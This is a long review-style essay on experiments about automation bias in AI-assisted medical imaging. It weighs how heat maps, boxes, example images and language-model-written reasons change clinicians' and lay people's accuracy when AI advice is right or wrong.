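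A Dutch eye-tracking study had a more favourable result. Jessie Gommers and colleagues asked 12 radiologists to read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI software and spent longer looking at real lesions. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they also spent less time on the rest of the breast. Gommers thought that low scores from the software reassured them and helped them read clearly normal exams quickly. That reassurance would be dangerous if the software had missed a cancer.

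The overall effect of these errors depends on how often the software misses a cancer. If it misses 10 of every 100, and readers recall 39% of those 10 instead of 71%, they would miss about 3 more cancers. To offset that, their sensitivity for the other 90 would have to rise by about 3.6 percentage points, which might well happen with good software. In the Nottingham test set, the software had missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the same drop in recall would be much harder to offset.

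Ordinary screening may also give readers more reason to relax than a test set does. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. Readers may also not notice when software gets worse. Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist, wrote in an editorial on the Nottingham study that even experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change after an update. She recommended that each institution regularly test its software on separate local data.

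### False alarms on brain scans

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to examine 20 brain scans with and without a commercial detection program. The program raised at least one false alarm on half the scans. The radiologists first saw five correct examples. When they used the program, they had to look at its marks before the original images.

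The program's false alarms easily swayed the three residents in the group. They were certain there was no aneurysm at those locations in 19 of 30 ratings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these findings with the program, up from 9 without it. Three board-certified radiologists were certain in 18 ratings without the program and 14 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Three experienced neuroradiologists were certain in 19 ratings both times.

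The same residents gained the most from the program. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, which was not statistically significant. All three groups also read faster with the program. The study is weak evidence about experience because each group had only three people, but its pattern matches what Dratsch and colleagues found. The Nottingham readers, who tended to dismiss false alarms, were also experienced.

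In practice, most flags from such a program would be false, as in breast screening. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that the program has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Out of 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 162, so only about one flag in ten would be right. A radiologist who ordered another scan after every flag would order many for people without an aneurysm.

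Some readers might follow a wrong flag without believing it. Two radiologists told the researchers they would feel compelled to follow up on the program's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. The resulting scan would count as over-reliance in an accuracy score, even though the radiologist had judged the image correctly.

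None of the program's errors in this study was a missed aneurysm. But many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned it for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss. That assumption could lead them to be less careful when the program marked nothing on a scan.

### Which errors an explanation could reach

When the software raises a false alarm, it marks a spot, and it can give a reason for the mark. Three of the ten false-positive cases in the aneurysm study involved an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. If the program had described a "round bulge with no branch leaving it", a radiologist could have looked for the branch and rejected the finding. A heat map over the same spot would have added little to the outline already there. A radiologist worried about lawsuits could also cite a specific error in the program's reasons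 when disagreeing with it in the report.

When software misses a disease, it usually displays no mark and therefore no explanation. A heat map could still cover the whole image, but Grad-CAM maps showed nothing relevant when networks confidently classified cancers as normal. MedicalPatchNet could display a low score for the square that contains a tumour, but a radiologist would notice the error only if they already suspected that square.

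An explanation of a low score could therefore help a reader who has noticed an abnormality and is about to dismiss it, like the radiologist in Conti's example of faint lines around a breast lesion. It would be of little help to a reader who never noticed the abnormality, unless it prompted them to search the whole image again.

Software can warn that its result is unreliable without marking anything on the image. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, reports on such a system for mammograms. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value (the share of people with a negative result who are healthy) of 94.6%. In ordinary screening, calling every woman healthy would give a negative predictive value of about 99.4%, so the test must have included a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening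 does. A warning can help only if the software is uncertain about the cancers it misses, because a cancer it confidently scored as normal would get neither a mark nor a warning.

Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors set thresholds to miss fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. This approach might suit experienced screening readers, but the residents in the aneurysm study believed many of the false alarms they saw. Extra marks also take time to review. The Nottingham readers spent a median of 34 seconds on exams with four or more marks and 25 seconds on exams with none.

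Changing the reading order may protect against inattention better than an explanation would. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to look at the films before the software's output, but the readers recorded a decision only after seeing both. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests that a safer workflow may require readers to document their own impression first, as the German screening sites did. Readers would then have to search every exam without knowing whether the software had marked it, but they would lose some of the time that a low score can save.

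## Whether marks, heat maps and similar cases help readers

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could not show whether its heat map reduced or increased errors. Since 2022, several teams have used chest X-rays, mammograms and brain scans to compare clinicians who see different explanations or none, with conflicting results.

### Marks on correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians chest X-rays with a correct diagnosis attached. Some physicians also saw the finding marked on the image. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from either an AI system or a human radiologist. Physicians were most accurate when the advice had both a mark and an AI label.

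Physicians in internal and emergency medicine improved significantly with the marks, but radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. This would be expected if the marks mainly helped readers find abnormalities, because radiologists would usually have found those anyway.

All the advice in this experiment was right, so a physician who accepted all of it would have had a perfect score. The marks may have helped physicians see the finding or just made the advice more convincing, and an experiment would need to include some wrong advice to distinguish these effects.

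### Boxes and example images

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University included wrong advice in an experiment published in 2024. Their 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters were residents. Each physician read eight chest X-rays. For each one, they looked at the image and a short patient history, then saw advice from an invented program, which they could accept, edit or discard. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random.

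The researchers assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. One group saw a local explanation, with boxes around the areas of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that the program had found the two similar. The researchers treated this as a global explanation.

| | Boxes | Example image |
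|---|---|---|
| Correct when advice was right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct when advice was wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

If 75% of the advice is right, as in the experiment, overall accuracy is about 75.5% with boxes (0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6) and about 70.5% with example images. Compared with example images, boxes raise accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice is right and lower it by 2.5 points when it is wrong. If p is the share of advice that is right, the two kinds of explanation give equal accuracy when p × 7.5 = (1 − p) × 2.5, or p = 0.25. Boxes give higher accuracy above that share, and no hospital would buy a model that was right only 25% of the time.

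The 2.5-point loss is uncertain because the physicians saw little wrong advice. Assuming the readings are independent, the true difference could plausibly range from a gain of about 6 points with boxes to a loss of about 11. A loss of 11 points would move the break-even point to about 60%, but boxes would still be the better choice with most models a hospital might consider.

The program was right 75% of the time, so a physician who accepted every suggestion would have been about as accurate as the physicians who saw boxes and more accurate than those who saw example images. If the program had been right 90% of the time and the physicians had behaved the same way, they would have been right 86% of the time with boxes and 79% with example images.

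About half of the boxes' advantage came from two of the eight X-rays. One showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the advice was correct, 97% of physicians diagnosed it correctly with boxes and 80% with an example image. The other showed a rib fracture, for which the figures were 64% and 46%. Without these two X-rays, the boxes' advantage shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.7. A rib fracture can be a thin line in a large image, and a box shows where it is, while a picture of another patient's fracture does not.

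A box can also make a healthy area look suspicious. For one normal X-ray, physicians were wrongly advised that it showed pneumonia. Of the 28 shown a box, 6 rejected this advice, compared with 11 of the 28 shown an example image. With so few physicians, the difference could be due to chance.

The program also stated a confidence level between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists only if the stated confidence was low, and helped the other physicians only if it was high. The researchers suggest that the other physicians were especially swayed by boxes shown with high confidence, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of example images shown with low confidence. But the boxes also fitted the finding more tightly when confidence was high, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stated confidence from that of the tighter fit.

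Physicians with boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "reliance without verification". The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnoses, so a hospital would probably have learned nothing by asking its physicians which display worked better.

Three radiologists, rather than a model, prepared the boxes and example images. Their boxes were probably better placed than a real model's would be, so the experiment tested explanations near their best. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind is better than advice alone.

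### Heat maps that showed a shortcut

In principle, a heat map centred on something irrelevant, such as a chest tube, should warn a clinician that the model has used a shortcut. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models deliberately trained to use shortcuts.

Researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results of patients with acute respiratory failure, and saw their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

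Researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a model's diagnostic ratings with heat maps and 231 to see the ratings alone. All participants first saw two patients without a model. They then saw six patients with ratings of how likely each of three diagnoses was. A standard model rated three of these patients, and a biased model rated the other three. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as older patients' low bone density.

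Without a model, participants were right in 73.0% of their assessments (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Ratings alone | Ratings with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, participants who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have made no difference. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased ratings. With the standard model, the extra 1.5 points with heat maps could also be due to chance.

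These figures indicate roughly how common such a bias can be before a model does more harm than good. With ratings alone, the gain of 2.9 points and the loss of 11.3 cancel out if the bias affects about 20% of patients. With heat maps, the threshold is about 33%. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that removing a bias helps much more than showing it on a heat map.

The Hospitalist reported that participants lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. Sarah Jabbour told the publication that the team had made the heat maps obviously wrong and was surprised that clinicians did not notice.

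The meaning of the maps may have been obvious only to someone who already knew about the bias. To interpret one, a clinician had to recognise that the bright area was bone, realise that bone density can reveal age, and conclude that the model had rated the patient's age rather than the lungs. The participants treat patients on hospital wards, and interpreting X-rays is not their main job. Radiologists, or clinicians with some training in recognising misleading maps, might have done better.

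Participants always assessed the patients without a model first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the changes from baseline. The comparison between people with and without heat maps doesn't have this problem, because both groups followed the same order. The experiment was also an online survey, and participants may take more care when treating real patients.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

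Two experiments used wrong BI-RADS categories, as Dratsch and colleagues had done, and reached opposite conclusions about heat maps.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 92 radiologists assigned a category to each breast in 15 mammograms. An AI suggested a category for each breast, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong, mostly by one step. The radiologists could click to see each suggestion. One group could see only the suggestion, another could also open a heat map, and a third could open both a heat map and a chart of features such as shape and margin. Four more groups had both explanations but differed in whether they first watched a video that praised AI, criticised it or did both.

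Across all the groups, radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference to their errors. Overall, they were right 64% of the time. They would have reached 73% by accepting every suggestion, since they were wrong in 70% of the cases where they disagreed with the suggestion.

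Radiologists opened the heat maps for 83% of the mammograms where they were available, usually before they looked at the suggested category, so lack of use does not explain why the heat maps failed. But they opened the chart for more than two seconds only 9% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a list of features helps.

A senior radiologist drew the heat maps, colouring the area most likely to be diseased. Such a map can show that a mass deserves attention, but not whether it belongs in category 3 or category 4, and this alone may explain the result. The groups were also small, with about 13 radiologists each if divided evenly, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. More than half of the radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

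*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, reports a large benefit. Six breast radiologists at a cancer centre in Milan read 200 mammograms without AI, with an AI-suggested category, and with both a suggested category and a Grad-CAM heat map. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggested categories up or down by one step. The radiologists saw some suggestions before making their own judgment and others afterwards.

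| Misled by the altered category | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion came first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Radiologist judged first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The heat maps roughly halved how often radiologists followed wrong advice. The least experienced pair improved most, with their rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0% when the suggestion came first. Judging the image before seeing the suggestion made little difference, so changing the reading order may not help much. Readers who have searched the whole image may still abandon a correct category once they see a different one.

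The researchers also used a statistical model that adjusted for other factors, and estimated that the odds of following wrong advice with a heat map were 0.56 times the odds without one. Starting from 36.1%, that would mean a fall to about 24%, which is still useful but much smaller than the fall to 17.8% in the raw counts.

The order of the rounds could also explain the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three rounds as sequential and lists the heat maps last. If all six radiologists followed that order, they were reading the same mammograms for the third time when they saw the heat maps. At least a month passed between rounds, so they probably did not remember many of the images. But they had already worked with suggestions that were wrong 30% of the time, and may have become more careful.

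The heat maps could also have revealed the errors. Grad-CAM computes a map from the network's own score, but the researchers changed the suggested category. Unless they also changed the maps, a radiologist might have seen "probably benign" beside a map that the network had produced while rating the lesion as suspicious. When a network makes a real mistake, the map and the wrong answer come from the same calculation and are more likely to agree. The mismatch would therefore make the heat maps seem to protect against errors better than they would in a clinic.

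The experiment had only six readers, so the result also depends heavily on a few people's habits. It is a good reason to repeat the experiment with the rounds in random order and with errors that a network actually made.

### Advice that clinicians reject

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 participants from 10 countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read the scans in three sessions in random order, once without AI, once with a plain prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports on the version of the trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 other physicians and trainees, and the predictions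 were right 80% of the time.

The marks made participants less likely to reject correct advice, and helped most on difficult scans that did show bleeding. Compared with no AI, correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28), which would raise a clinician's accuracy from 80% to about 88%. But this gain includes the effect of the correct prediction itself, so it overstates what the marks added. Correct advice with marks also shortened each reading by an estimated 1.8 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

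Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice. This is consistent with the mammography experiments, in which wrong advice was very damaging, because wrong advice is more dangerous on any one scan but less common. For example, if predictions are right 80% of the time, a participant who reads 50 scans receives right advice on 40 and wrong advice on 10. Rejecting 15% of the right advice causes 6 errors, while following 40% of the wrong advice causes 4.

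*Calibrating Reliance* also found that rejected advice was the larger problem. In its simulations, more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and endoscopy, gave their own answer before seeing the model's. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, partly because they often kept a wrong answer when the model had the right one. People who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

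An explanation that makes advice more convincing is useful when clinicians often don't use a good model's advice, but it could do harm if they already accept nearly everything the model advises.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in more than their results.

| Experiment | Readers | Explanation compared with | Share of advice wrong or biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, X-rays | Radiologists and other physicians | Advice alone | None |
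| Prinster and colleagues, X-rays | Radiologists and other physicians | Another explanation | 25% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, respiratory failure | Hospital clinicians | Ratings alone | 50% |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, mammograms | Radiologists | Suggestion alone | 27% |
| Pesapane and colleagues, mammograms | Breast radiologists | Suggestion alone | 30% |
| Gaube and colleagues, brain scans | Radiologists and other physicians | Advice alone and no AI | 20% |

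The results differ partly because the tasks differed. Marks helped most clearly when readers had to find something, such as a broken rib or a small bleed. They did little for the radiologists in the larger mammography experiment, who had to decide how suspicious a lesion was. A mark can help a reader find a lesion without explaining anything about the model, and it would help just as much if a colleague had drawn it.

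An explanation can help readers reject wrong advice only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. The boxes in the Johns Hopkins experiment looked equally professional whether the advice was right or wrong, because radiologists had drawn them to support whichever diagnosis the program proposed. The biased models' heat maps looked different, but ward clinicians did not recognise the difference. In Milan, experienced breast radiologists may have recognised a mismatch that the experiment had created. A heat map that doesn't accurately show what the model relied on could also look odd or reassuring for reasons unrelated to the model's answer.

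Even if explanations tend to look different when a model is wrong, an odd one may not justify rejecting the advice. Suppose a heat map looks odd to a radiologist in 30% of cases when the model is wrong and in 10% of cases when it is right. If the model is wrong in 25 of 100 cases, the radiologist will see about 7.5 odd maps with wrong advice and 7.5 with right advice, so an odd map means an even chance of error. If the model is wrong in only 10 of 100 cases, there will be about 3 odd maps with wrong advice and 9 with right advice, so the advice is still right three times out of four. An odd map is then a reason to look again, but a radiologist who rejected the advice every time a map looked odd would do worse than one who ignored the maps. Experiments in which the model is often wrong can therefore make odd maps seem more useful than they would be with a good model.

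Some of the disagreement between studies is also due to chance. Researchers include enough correct advice to keep the model believable, so few readings come with wrong advice. When the model's ratings were biased, the results of Jabbour and colleagues were compatible with heat maps having no effect on accuracy and with heat maps improving it by 7 percentage points. A 5-point improvement would be worth having, but most of these experiments could not reliably detect it.

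### A review of 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most used heat maps or similar displays. The table counts only the studies that explicitly measured an outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
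| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety, including resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the review, two-thirds of the studies of decisions were positive, which looks much better than the experiments above. But the review does not include the two largest of those experiments, which had 220 participants (Johns Hopkins) and 457 (Jabbour and colleagues). Its own largest study had 118. It also excluded hand-drawn explanations, and so left out the 92 radiologists who did not benefit significantly from heat maps.

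Of the 51 included studies, 33 had 10 or fewer clinicians, and the smallest had one. The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low, although these figures add up to 52. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, however good its design, and the Milan experiment would also be high-risk under that rule. The studies were too different to combine into one estimate, and simply counting studies gives a study of six people the same weight as a study of a hundred.

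The count also includes benefits that came from the model's answer rather than from an explanation. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when the researchers added a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results, but the heat map added only 0.8 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the changes neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of the heat map, 31% were wrong.

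Other studies in the review suggest that extra detail can hinder clinicians. In a study with a low risk of bias, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour with its own confidence figures. They were most accurate with the simplest display and found the detailed ones harder to understand. In another study, adding colour-coded maps to a model's predictions did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists.

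Only six results concern safety, and they are the most relevant to whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. In one, ten clinicians went along with the model 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had deliberately misclassified. The two positive results came from displays designed to make people reconsider, one showing evidence for and against a diagnosis and the other showing similar past cases.

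The reviewers conclude that examples help more consistently than heat maps. This seems to conflict with the Johns Hopkins experiment, where example images did worse than boxes when the advice was right. But the comparisons are different. A box shows where a finding is, which a heat map may fail to do. Also, the example image at Johns Hopkins always supported the program's diagnosis, whereas a set of past cases with different diagnoses lets the reader compare them.

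The evidence for examples is also limited. In the study with 118 participants, people trusted heat maps less than edited images that showed what would have changed the model's answer. But the participants were not experts in the task, and greater trust does not show that doctors would diagnose more accurately. In the study of similar past cases, 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a study of six clinicians, explanations based on typical images and named features raised confidence in the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

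## Whether written reasons help readers

People who ask for explanations usually want to know which findings point to the diagnosis and why, rather than just see a box or a heat map. Language models can write such reasons for any case, and several experiments have tested whether reading them improves diagnosis.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results. In the study, 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a published series of diagnostic puzzles. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from the puzzle's answer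 options.

One group of 24 worked without help. The other three groups received text about each case from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. For one group, the researchers had told the model only to diagnose the patient. For another, they had asked it to list and explain five possible diagnoses, most likely first. For the last, they had asked it to diagnose the patient and explain its reasoning step by step. They left the model's errors in the text.

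| | Radiologists | Average length | Model right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first entry, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasons were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

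The "bare" answer, however, was 63 words long and often included a short rationale, so the experiment compares brief reasons with fuller ones. In a published example, a 59-year-old woman developed pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for years. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The bare answer mentioned the mass in her eye and the growths in her liver, and named melanoma as a possible source. The step-by-step answer gave melanoma as the diagnosis, with six supporting points. The ranked list explained five diagnoses at length but omitted melanoma.

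In this example, the case description already reported the masses in the eye socket and the liver. The model could have written nearly all of its rationale from that description alone. A radiologist who opens a new scan has no such summary, and the hard part is often noticing the mass. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reasoning from known findings than about reading images.

### More right answers, or better use of them?

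The model was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only an answer. If radiologists follow correct advice 90% of the time and would all have missed the extra case without it, that case adds 4.5 points to their accuracy, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage. It adds less if some of them would have diagnosed it correctly anyway.

When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasons still multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.65 compared with the bare answer. They also ran an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were right, or all three were wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. On these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the bare answer, and step-by-step reasons had no significant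 effect. Scores this high mean that the model was right on nearly all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about how radiologists handle its errors. The restriction also removed the cases where the formats differed most.

Other adjustments weakened the result. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the advantage over the bare answer was 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9. Each group had only 23 or 24 people, so a few unusually good radiologists could account for much of the advantage. When the researchers adjusted instead for the time radiologists spent and the length of the texts and answers, the advantage fell to 2.5 points. But length is part of what makes an explanation detailed, so this adjustment may have removed some of the real effect.

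The most direct test of the researchers' conclusion is how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model.

| Model's diagnosis | Model's explanation | Bare answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

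When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model as often with step-by-step reasons as with the answer alone. If the reasons had helped them find errors, they should have followed the model less often when they saw them. The advantage of step-by-step reasons seems to have come mainly from correct advice, which the model gave slightly more often and the radiologists accepted slightly more often.

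Radiologists also did not seem to depend much on the reasoning when judging a diagnosis. They agreed with a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when its step-by-step explanation contained errors, and 90.8% of the time when it did not. This could be sensible, because a radiologist who recognises the disease has no reason to reject the diagnosis over a flawed argument for it.

Readers did much worse with the ranked list when its advice was wrong, although it was the longest text and gave a reason for every entry. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so readers stop looking for others. In three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. The comparison is rough because the formats were wrong on different numbers of cases (five for the bare answer, seven for the list and four for step-by-step reasons),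 and some wrong diagnoses are more believable than others.

As in the Johns Hopkins experiment, users' ratings did not show which format worked better. Radiologists in every group that received help rated it about equally useful.

### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared written reasons with heat maps, similar images and a prediction without an explanation. In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background took a short lesson on melanoma, then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without a model's prediction. The prediction was right for 10 photographs and wrong for 2.

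An image network made the diagnoses. The researchers then gave each diagnosis and its photograph to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and told it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V therefore justified whatever diagnosis it received, right or wrong, and its text could not show how the network had reached that diagnosis.

The table shows how far each display changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

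| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published version by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports the same results for written reasons, rounded to about 13% and 21%.

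Heat maps had little effect. Written reasons made people more likely to follow the prediction, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of predictions that are right, the two effects cancel when p × 4.8 = (1 − p) × 6.5, so written reasons raise average accuracy when p is above about 0.575.

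Almost any model worth using would meet this condition. Half the photographs showed melanoma, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a prediction must be right more than about 63% of the time to improve people's accuracy on its own, and more than about 61% of the time with written reasons. A model good enough to help lay people at all would therefore help them more, on average, with written reasons. This assumes that people would react the same way to a more or less accurate model.

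Most of the improvement from the model's help came from people correctly recognising harmless moles, which spares them worry but doesn't find cancers. Someone who shows a chatbot a photograph at home may never see a doctor if the answer is reassuring.

GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often cited real but ambiguous ones. In one example, the network classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the written explanation correctly described the mole's two halves as not matching. Harmless moles can also be uneven, but a lay person who checked the description against the photograph would have found it accurate and become more confident in the wrong answer.

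Poor explanations also persuaded people. Three dermatologists rated the quality of each explanation. When the prediction was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons improved people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did. This suggests that people responded to how the text sounded rather than how well it supported the diagnosis.

### Were physicians really resistant to errors?

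Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. The analysis focused on four diseases, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Without help, the physicians put the right diagnosis first for 11.5% of the images. The model's predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

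Physicians improved most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with written reasons (17.7 points). The 8.1-point difference was not significant in the preprint, where the interval ran from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports the same ranking for the published version.

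Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu suggests that experienced physicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against their training, while lay people use the same explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with, which makes the result hard to interpret.

Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 points, even if they copy every wrong prediction. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without help and lost 21.1 points with written reasons, nearly a third of their unaided accuracy. The same proportional loss would have lowered physicians' accuracy by about 3.5 points. With about 38 physicians for each type of explanation and two wrong predictions each on the main diseases, that is a loss of two or three correct answers, which is too small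 for the experiment to have detected reliably.

Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the ways wrong advice could influence these physicians. Their first diagnosis was wrong for nearly nine images in ten, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another leaves accuracy unchanged. In a clinic, though, a physician who replaced a wrong but harmless diagnosis with another wrong one might prescribe a drug that worsens the patient's real disease.

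The physicians also often failed to adopt correct advice. The model was right on 8 of the 10 images of the main diseases, but physicians who had its help put the correct diagnosis first only about 33% of the time across all 10. This means they put the model's correct diagnoses first at most 41% of the time. They often listed the correct diagnosis second or third, and it was among their three diagnoses for about 60% of images. Their apparent resistance to the model's errors may partly have been a general reluctance to change their first choice.

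Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who followed the model more than the physicians did. Both groups saw equally difficult images, so this is some evidence that experience matters. But one of the measures exaggerates the role of deference, because it counted people as deferential if they were never right when the model was wrong. The model was wrong on two images, and someone with an 11.5% chance of recognising each disease would miss both about 78% of the time, even without following the model. This also helps explain why "deferential" people did worse unaided, since people who know less are more likely to get those two images wrong.

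Written reasons did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without the model and 0.49 with written reasons. A physician who can tell when a diagnosis is likely to be wrong knows better when to refer a patient to a dermatologist, even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate.

### Written reasons before or after the first diagnosis

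Half the participants in each of Xu's experiments made their own diagnosis before they saw the model's output. The others saw it from the start, then reconsidered each image with the output hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

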